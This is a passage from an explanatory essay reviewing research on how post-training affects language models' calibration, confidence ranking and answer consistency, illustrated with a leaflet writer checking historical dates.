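The chapel's top answer has an equally strong rival, so sharpening can never raise it above 50%. The theatre's top answer has four weak rivals, so sharpening with a large enough power would raise it almost to 100%. Someone who sees only the top probability would then trust the theatre's date more than the chapel's, even though the theatre's date is less likely to be right if the original probabilities matched the model's accuracy. Someone who sees all the probabilities could still undo the sharpening.

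Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling can reorder a classifier's predictions for the same reason. This standard correction fits a single temperature to a model's outputs. When the model chooses from a fixed list, it is the same operation as raising the probabilities to a power. In their experiments with three image classifiers, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. Such order flips may therefore matter little when the temperature change is modest. Methods that added new evidence did better, and averaging five separately trained networks helped most.

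Sharpening acts on whole replies, so it also favors a date the model nearly always words the same way over one whose probability is spread over many wordings, as with the replies beginning "In" and "The" in the previous section. This can change which date is most likely, and someone who sees only the dates' sharpened probabilities can't work out the original ones.

Real training is also unlikely to apply the same power to every question. If it sharpened the mill question with a power of 8 and the school question with a power of 2, their top probabilities would be 99.9% and 98.8%. The less reliable answer would then have the higher probability, even with only two possible answers per question. To undo this, a user would need to know how strongly training had sharpened each question, which can't be worked out from the probabilities alone.

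### Resolved, rescaled or lost

When a model becomes more confident, one of three things may have happened. Training may have resolved the uncertainty, so that the model is now right where it used to be unsure. It may have rescaled the confidence, leaving the accuracy and the order of the answers as they were. Or it may have made reliable and unreliable answers look the same, in which case the information is lost to the user. For the leaflet writer's list, the three outcomes might look like this:

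| Outcome | Accuracy on the two halves | Confidence she sees | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 95% and 95% | 99% for all | 0.5 |
| Rescaled | 95% and 65% | 99% and 93% | 0.75 |
| Lost | 95% and 65% | 99% for all | 1.0 |

She can't distinguish the best outcome from the worst by the model's confidence alone. She would have to check some of the answers, and even a falling error rate wouldn't be enough to tell her, because accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to spot.

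A model can accurately report how consistent its answers are and still mislead readers about whether they are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that a model's wording should reflect how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose training turns a model's 55% preference for 1887 as the bridge's opening year into near certainty, without new evidence. The model would then meet this standard by stating 1887 with full confidence, even if the bridge opened in 1878. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They also list preserving the base model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

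Rewarding right answers can push a model to become too certain. Suppose that, based on the information a model has, one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 30% chance. If the model gives the first answer with probability u, its expected reward is 0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u, which is highest when u is 1. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, is best on average when u is 0.7.

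*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. It measured the probabilities the models gave to each option in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, after a short chain of thought. Models trained with GRPO, which rewarded right answers, gave at least 99% confidence to between 61% and 69% of their wrong answers. Models trained on the Brier score did so for about 1% or less. Temperature scaling made the GRPO models less overconfident but did not fix how their confidence ranked right answers against wrong ones. With the best possible confidence cutoff, the Brier-trained models could answer between 12 and 38 percentage points more of the questions than the GRPO models while keeping errors to 20%.

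This comparison doesn't show that GRPO destroyed information, because the GRPO models may never have gained what the Brier-trained ones learned. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence of loss in a smaller follow-up. They took copies of their smallest model, already trained on the Brier score, and continued training some the same way and others with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was almost the same, but the GRPO versions gave at least 99% confidence to 43% of their wrong answers, against 1% for the others. The GRPO versions also had a higher error rate averaged over all possible confidence cutoffs. Since accuracy was about equal, this higher average suggests that their confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

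On a second task, in which the model judged whether proposed answers to school mathematics problems were right, GRPO again made it far more overconfident. But accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than with continued Brier training, and the average error rate over all cutoffs was lower. The rise in overconfidence looked much the same on both tasks, even though GRPO made confidence less useful on the first and improved decisions on the second. These were exploratory runs of one small model, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs in larger models.

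### Whether a more accurate model needs fewer warnings

A more accurate model needs fewer warnings, so a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for losing some of them. The leaflet writer's original chatbot is right 80% of the time, and with its accurate signal she loses 0.75 per answer. Suppose a new chatbot is right 91% of the time but gives every answer in the same confident tone. Since 91% is above her cutoff, she accepts everything and loses 0.9 per answer. The chatbot's error rate has fallen from 20% to 9%, but the share of dates she prints wrong has risen from 2.5% to 9%, because she used to catch most of the errors. The new chatbot would need to be right at least 92.5% of the time to leave her no worse off. At 95%, she would be clearly better off, even without any warnings.

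Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the trade-off between accuracy and warnings. Each of 110 people watched 100 short animations of colored dots and judged which of four colors was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their answer before learning the correct one. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
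|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time was no more accurate than people working alone, but it helped them more than did three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. Its confidence was an almost perfect guide to when people should listen to it.

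Real models don't offer such good signals. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In roughly that range, the experiment showed smaller gains, with an increase from 0.76 to 0.89 adding about 4 percentage points. A moderate gain in accuracy could therefore offset a moderate loss of discrimination. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. Even before any sharpening, someone relying on such a signal would spend much of her time checking answers that were right.

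The benefit of a warning also depends on what the person can do about it. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, the alternative to the AI's answer is the person's own guess. If that guess is no better than chance, the person should always follow the AI, and only the AI's accuracy matters. The leaflet writer may know nothing about the bridge, but she can go to the archive, so a warning is useful to her. Without the archive, she could only print the chatbot's date or leave it out.

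## Whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy before and after post-training

The second premise, that sharpening removes information rather than just rescaling it, is easiest to test on the model's own probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They compared the probability a model gave each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

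Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. With lettered options, an answer is a single token, so its probability isn't split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a version of their model trained with RLHF. It looked badly overconfident, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For single-token answers, a temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes sharpening with a power of 2.5. For example, it lowers a 90% probability on one of two options to 71%. The same temperature worked for all three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly rescaled the probabilities. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning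 might distort them in ways that no temperature could fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen a model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. But calibration also varies between models for other reasons. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while answers to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

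### Calibration over meanings

The leaflet writer asks the chatbot for a year without giving it options to choose from. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied calibration on open questions like hers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, usually using a second language model. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the share is 70%, the largest group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

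Developers train base models to minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. They don't train for semantic calibration directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it emerges as a by-product, because a model that lacked it could easily reduce its loss.

Suppose that on one set of questions a model gives its top answer 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower the top answer to 60% and scale up all the others in proportion, from 30% in total to 40%. When the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. When another answer is right, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average change is

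0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the adjustment pays. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that a long training run makes all the easy reductions in loss, and that the adjustment is easy to learn. The second assumption is not obvious, because a model writes one token at a time. To make "1887" less likely at the end of a sentence, it may have to change the probabilities of the first word. The researchers therefore expect calibration only where a model can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed. The model does not need to identify the right answer.

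The study tested this argument on school mathematics problems by training a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the distribution of that model's answers. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The poorly calibrated cases were mostly those where the model wrote a chain of thought, and the add-on also predicted poorly in those cases. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the argument doesn't guarantee calibration for answers that follow a chain of thought.

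There is also no reason to expect calibration from training that rewards right answers, because it favors always giving the likelier answer, as the earlier calculation showed. DPO uses a logarithmic loss, but the loss applies to which of two answers people prefer, so it does not push an answer's probability towards its chance of being true. Models trained in these ways could still be calibrated, but nothing in their training makes that likely.

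### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked for answers as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, after a chain of thought.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, which got many more answers wrong. Many of the post-trained models were badly calibrated, and usually overconfident.

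A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helped to trace the loss of calibration to DPO. The version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than either the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as base training. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found something similar in models that answer questions about images, where fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it.

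Supervised fine-tuning can still harm calibration. Cross-entropy training fits a model's probabilities to its training text, so they match the truth only as well as the text does. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on solutions from just two other models. If such teacher models confidently repeat a mistake, cross-entropy training will make the student model confident of it too. Nakkiran and colleagues note that, for a similar reason, their theory does not cover questions about common misconceptions.

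With chains of thought, both base and post-trained models became underconfident on school mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 chains lead to the right number and the other 20 lead to various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. When nearly every question looks like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. On harder competition problems, base models were still underconfident, but post-trained models were overconfident.

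This underconfidence applies only to the most common of the 50 answers. Someone who receives a single answer to the problem above has a 60% chance of getting the right number, so the 60% is accurate for her. She would have to sample more answers to benefit from the majority being right.

### Confident errors on 22,267 questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the errors that a confidence filter would miss. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, taking the most likely token at each step. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The last column of the table shows what share of the answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

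| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or more, before → after | Right answers at 95% or more, before → after | Share wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 2,378 → 4,133 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 1,885 → 5,140 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 1,406 → 4,996 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 1,690 → 4,766 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 2,727 → 6,727 | 4% → 23% |

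Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Those ratios are large partly because the base models made very few such errors, and confident right answers also became about two to four times as common. The last column is more useful to someone who accepts every answer above 95%. They would have been wrong about one time in 30 with the base models, and between one time in ten and one in four with the post-trained ones.

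The study's tables are inconsistent about whether post-training made the models more accurate. In the main results, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42%, but a breakdown of the same questions by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. The difference matters because a rise in accuracy would justify some increase in confidence. The counts of confident errors are also inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, the main results show 50 before post-training and 1,768 after, but a second experiment on the same questions shows 92 and 924.

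That second experiment tested whether the prompts were to blame. The base models had seen two solved examples before each question, whereas the post-trained models had received an instruction in their usual chat format. When the researchers gave the post-trained models only the bare question, confident errors fell a long way:

| Model | Base model with examples | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
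|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the rise in confident errors. But in their counts, dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The bare question also left out the solved examples, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Ordinary users get the chat format, so the higher counts recorded with it are closer to what they would face.

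The measure of confidence can itself mislead, because it is the geometric mean of the probabilities of every token in the reply. Suppose a chatbot gives the year 1887 a probability of 55% in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens are certain. The sentence scores 0.55^(1/10), or 94%, although the chatbot is unsure of the year, the only fact in the sentence. Variety in wording can also lower the score. In one series of Mistral models, a fine-tuned version that answered in full sentences made only 13 errors with confidence above 95%, against 186 for its base model. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, the fine-tuned version made 1,473 errors, against 1,341 for the base model.

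The most reliable part of the study avoids this problem. It follows a Llama 3.1 model through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and the answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. The share of answers above the confidence threshold that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused part of the increase, though 8% is not far above the 5% that good calibration would allow.

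None of these counts shows whether sharpening removed information or only rescaled the model's confidence. Sharpening can push wrong answers above a fixed confidence threshold without changing how the answers rank by confidence, as it would with the mill's date in the earlier example.

Huang, Li and colleagues report how well confidence separates right from wrong among the answers above the line. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.66 for the post-trained Mistral model and 0.72 for the Qwen one, so the probabilities still carried some information. But discarding the least confident fifth of the answers above the line raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Without the same test on the base models, we can't tell how much of this weakness post-training caused.

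The network's internal activations may retain more of the information. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of a Mistral model after ten passes of DPO. In the middle and late layers, the classifiers separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. However, a chatbot's users can't access this information.

### Repairing the numbers

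If post-training has mostly rescaled a model's probabilities, an engineer can correct them, usually by temperature scaling. The engineer finds the temperature that brings the model's confidence closest to its accuracy on questions with known answers, then applies it to later questions.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared this with further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested four models trained with RLHF or DPO, first on questions of the same kinds and then on a new set of school science questions. The table gives the calibration errors.

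| Model | Same kinds: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | New set: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on familiar kinds of question. On the new set, it worked very well for Vicuna but hardly at all for Olmo 2, so a temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Fine-tuning usually reduced this error more and also made the models slightly more accurate. Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration, and passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B because it was already fairly well calibrated, so the starting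 errors are not typical of post-trained models.

Later methods are more flexible than applying a single temperature. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) varies the temperature from token to token, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct its post-trained version. The base model could supply lost information that adjusting the post-trained model's probabilities cannot recover. But this requires access to the base model, which companies that sell closed chatbots rarely offer.

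Temperature scaling cannot separate a reliable answer from an unreliable one if both have the same probabilities. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 99% to all the leaflet writer's dates. The best correction would relabel them all as 80%, and she would still have to check every one. Xiao and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a model for calibration alone. It drifted towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

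The repair also needs token probabilities and questions with known answers, and the leaflet writer has neither. A company that has both must repeat the repair whenever it changes the model or the kind of question.

### When calibration and ranking move apart

To find out whether post-training destroys information, researchers need to measure ranking as well as calibration. Papers sometimes use "calibration" for both. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, report that asking a question in several paraphrases improves "calibration", but they use AUROC, which measures ranking (also called discrimination).

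Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared a model's probabilities with its accuracy before and after further training. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it in three ways on the same seven tasks. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, they used the probability of the model's chosen answer as its confidence. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

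| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their summary that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but their table only partly supports this. Calibration error fell under both methods, which they attribute to the rise in accuracy. The ranking, measured by AUROC, barely changed under GRPO and got worse only under DPO. On school mathematics, DPO lowered the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.047, while the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Someone who looked only at calibration would conclude that DPO had made the model's confidence more useful.

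Supervised fine-tuning improved both measures. The model may have learned something new rather than recovered information lost in earlier training, because the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks and included practice at judging answers. The experiment also began after the developer's own reinforcement learning, so it can't show how that stage affected the ranking.

For probabilities, then, the second premise has only weak support. Post-training often makes models overconfident, and preference training does so more reliably than supervised fine-tuning. But RLHF mostly rescaled the probabilities in Anthropic's early test, and further GRPO did not change the ranking of answers in Qwen3-4B. The clearest evidence of worse ranking comes from DPO in that model and from the small GRPO experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the effect appeared on one of two tasks. A developer who can read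 the probabilities may therefore still have most of the information about uncertainty, even when the probabilities are far too high.

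## Disagreement between repeated answers

Anyone can test how steady a model's answer is by asking the same question again, even if the company that runs the model hides its token probabilities. Sharpening makes this test less informative, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will seldom give another. Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers well, since an answer at 99.9% ranks above one at 98%. But if you ask each question ten times, the replies will often be identical in both cases, so they won't show which answer had the higher probability.

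### Counting answers by meaning

Suppose the leaflet writer asks ten times when the bridge opened. Here are three sets of replies she might get.

| Replies | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 six times, 1878 four times | 0.6 | 0.97 bits |
| 1887 six times, 1878 three times, 1889 once | 0.6 | 1.30 bits |
| 1887 six times, four other years once each | 0.6 | 1.77 bits |

Self-consistency is the share of replies that give the most common answer, so it is the same in all three rows. Semantic entropy also depends on how the other replies are spread. If p is the share of replies that give a particular answer, the formula is

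H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the different answers. For the middle row, this is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30. Ten identical replies have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have 3.32.

The entropy is "semantic" because it counts meanings rather than strings of text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if a language model or a smaller program judged that each implied the other. The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The year doesn't imply the day, so the program counted two meanings and flagged the answer as doubtful, which would be a false alarm for a leaflet that needs only the year.

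The researchers tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. All six models were chat or instruct versions, so disagreement between repeated answers still predicted errors fairly well after post-training. It may have predicted them better before post-training, but the study did not test the base versions.

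The formula above needs only counts of answers, so it can be used with closed chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well as a version that also used the model's probabilities. They adapted it to longer text and tested it on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have little written about them online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and collected three new answers to each question. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

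### Errors that never vary

If all ten replies are 1887, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, even if the bridge opened in 1878. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, a model may name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and get one letter of it wrong on the next. They state that the method doesn't help with errors a model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training text.

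In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) ran a pilot to see how common such errors are. They sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers, all ten outputs were identical. The share with identical meaning must be at least as high, and may be higher because the model can repeat an error in different words.

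If semantic entropy ranked every other error perfectly, the 12 percent of errors that were unanimous would lower its AUROC from 1.0 to between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on how many right answers were also unanimous. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.705 for the same model and dataset, so most of the weakness must have other causes, such as errors that the model repeated most of the time and right answers that it gave inconsistently.

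Models repeat an error much more often when they are nearly certain of it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 wrong answers that post-trained models had given at least 95% probability and sampled ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 0.7, the same false answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1.0, these figures fell to 44% and 50%, but the right answer appeared only 12% and 11% of the time. A higher temperature would therefore have made the leaflet writer more suspicious, but it would not often have given her the right year.

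They also tried a practical rule of asking five times and withholding the answer if fewer than 60% of the replies agreed. It removed only 6.3% of Mistral's confident errors and 1.5% of Qwen's. A control run without any check removed 3.7% and 0.5%, so the rule itself accounts for only part of these reductions. It kept at least 99% of the right answers for both models.

### Whether post-training weakens the signal

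These figures describe only post-trained models, so they can't show that post-training made errors more repetitive, though it plausibly could. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a reward for correctness gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree with each other. A model could therefore come to repeat one wrong answer without any penalty for the repetition.

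The most dramatic evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who claim that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. If that held for factual questions in general, repeating a question would be almost useless for checking a post-trained model's answer.

The study's detailed results do not support such a broad conclusion. No table reports the 0.78. The near-chance results in the tables are for self-consistency (0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B). They come from 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a probability of at least 95%. The 0.51 probably comes from a similar selection.

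Looking only at confident answers lowers the score of almost any measure of confidence. Suppose ten replies to a question can be unanimous, mostly in agreement, or badly split. These outcomes occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively, when the model is right, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then has an AUROC of 0.76. But if a researcher keeps only the unanimous questions, every answer has the same agreement score and the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed. Selecting answers by their token probability has a similar but weaker effect. A fair test would compare both models on all their answers, or on only their confident ones.

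The selection can't be the whole explanation, because the token probabilities of these same answers, with the AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.72 given earlier, still contained information that ten samples missed. There is also an error somewhere in these results. For Qwen, the table lists self-consistency as catching 95% of the errors with no false alarms, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, but the AUROC printed beside it is 0.516.

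Other studies make a general collapse to 0.51 unlikely. Farquhar and colleagues included Mistral-7B-Instruct in their tests, and semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 in every model family. Li and colleagues got lower results, 0.66 to 0.78 across three post-trained models and three question sets, but these are still well above chance.

Yu and colleagues trained three models with ordinary RLVR on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and measured semantic entropy on that set and three others before and after training. The average AUROC went from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.782 for Qwen, and from 0.743 to 0.748 for Mistral. The changes varied by question set. For example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, where its accuracy also rose from 19% to 31%, but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on NQ-Open, a set of open-domain questions that it had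 not trained on.

This is better evidence than the claimed fall to 0.51, but it covers only a short stretch of post-training. The Llama model was an Instruct version, so it had already had whatever fine-tuning and preference training Meta gave it. Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only two percentage points, and a model that has barely changed is a weak test of training's effects. Olmo 3's early loss of variety suggests that supervised fine-tuning may matter more than RLVR for this effect. There is still no clean comparison of a base model with its finished chatbot on all questions, using the same measure.

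### Agreement between long chains of thought

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks, comparing self-consistency (agreement between repeated answers) with the models' stated confidence. The combined signal in the table is the average of self-consistency and the stated confidence attached to the most common answer. All figures are AUROC.

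| Signal | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement between eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

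Two answers scored on both self-consistency and stated confidence did better than eight answers scored on either signal alone. One reason is that two answers can only match, for a self-consistency of 1, or differ, for a self-consistency of 0.5, so most questions tie and stated confidence breaks the ties. With equal weights, two matching answers get a combined score of 0.95 if stated confidence is 90% and 0.80 if it is 60%. Two differing answers get only 0.70 even at 90% confidence. The two signals were also least correlated when there were few samples, so each had the most to add to the other. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals had some weight.

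The near tie in mathematics between one stated confidence and agreement between two answers is somewhat misleading because it depends on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems where agreement scored 0.83 and stated confidence 0.66. AIME is so small that its results are uncertain by several hundredths. Stated confidence was clearly ahead on the two larger mathematics sets, and over all 17 tasks it scored lower than agreement only on AIME and law.

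Extra samples also help less when a model repeats the same errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agreement between DeepSeek-R1-8B's answers improved from 0.67 with two samples to 0.77 with eight. At the same temperature, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.60 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The most likely reason is that Qwen repeated most of its few remaining errors every time, although mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect.

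Del and colleagues also varied how long a model reasons, comparing gpt-oss-20b's high and low effort settings on mathematics, physics and psychology with equal token budgets. Under long reasoning, agreement between answers was a markedly weaker signal of uncertainty, while stated confidence remained a strong one. One possible explanation is that a long chain of thought tries several solutions and drops some before answering, so doubt that would otherwise make separate answers differ appears only within each chain. Long reasoning may also remove careless slips, which vary between answers, and leave consistent errors that come from missing knowledge. Agreement would then become a worse signal even as the answers improved.

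Both settings use the same trained weights, so the difference is an effect of longer reasoning. The study does not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. It does suggest that training could weaken disagreement indirectly, because developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning.

### What people do with several answers

Disagreement helps only people who see it, and few people look for it. For *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who already used language models, half of them almost daily. All ten said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT or a similar interface the same question several times and compare the replies.

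In an earlier session, the researchers had encouraged five other people to do that, and all of them generated up to five replies per question. One participant would have trusted the model if the first three replies agreed, and would have read only three even if given ten. This habit is probably not unusual, and it offers poor protection against a sharpened model. If the four possible dates of the bridge have probabilities of 55%, 25%, 10% and 10%, three replies all agree 18% of the time. Sharpening with a power of 2 raises this to 49%, and a power of 4 raises it to 88%.

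RELIC is a program that makes the comparison for the user. It collects more replies to the same request, splits the first reply into single claims, and shows how many of the other replies support or contradict each claim. The ten participants used it to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. They interpreted the display differently. Some deleted any claim that most replies left out, while others kept such claims as long as no reply contradicted them. One participant found that the replies gave different years for an award, all after 2000, and changed "2007" to "2000s". The leaflet writer could likewise replace dates between 1878 and 1897 with "in the late nineteenth century".

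Participants rated the program 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people caught, so their study can't show whether the display led to better decisions.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had nineteen people at a university each consider one question under three conditions: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same color. After each condition, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these.

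That result is weak evidence that several answers make no difference. The study split 19 participants among four very different questions, with four or five people on each, and the researchers raise low statistical power as a concern. It also measured overall trust, which might not change even if a warning worked well, because a good warning should lower trust in bad answers and raise it in good ones.

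The interviews suggest that people interpret disagreement between answers in conflicting ways. One participant said that different answers showed the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. Agreement was persuasive, sometimes too persuasive. One person said "I wouldn't even check Google" after repeatedly getting the same main answer about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn.

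One of the four questions, a riddle about which of three unrelated women has an elder brother, shows how agreement can mislead. Keira is an eldest child with a brother, Clarissa is a youngest child with a brother, and Olive is a youngest child with a sister, so the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight name Keira first, so taking the majority answer would have given the wrong result. Several of the eight also contain contradictions, such as that Keira has an elder brother and that her brother must be younger.

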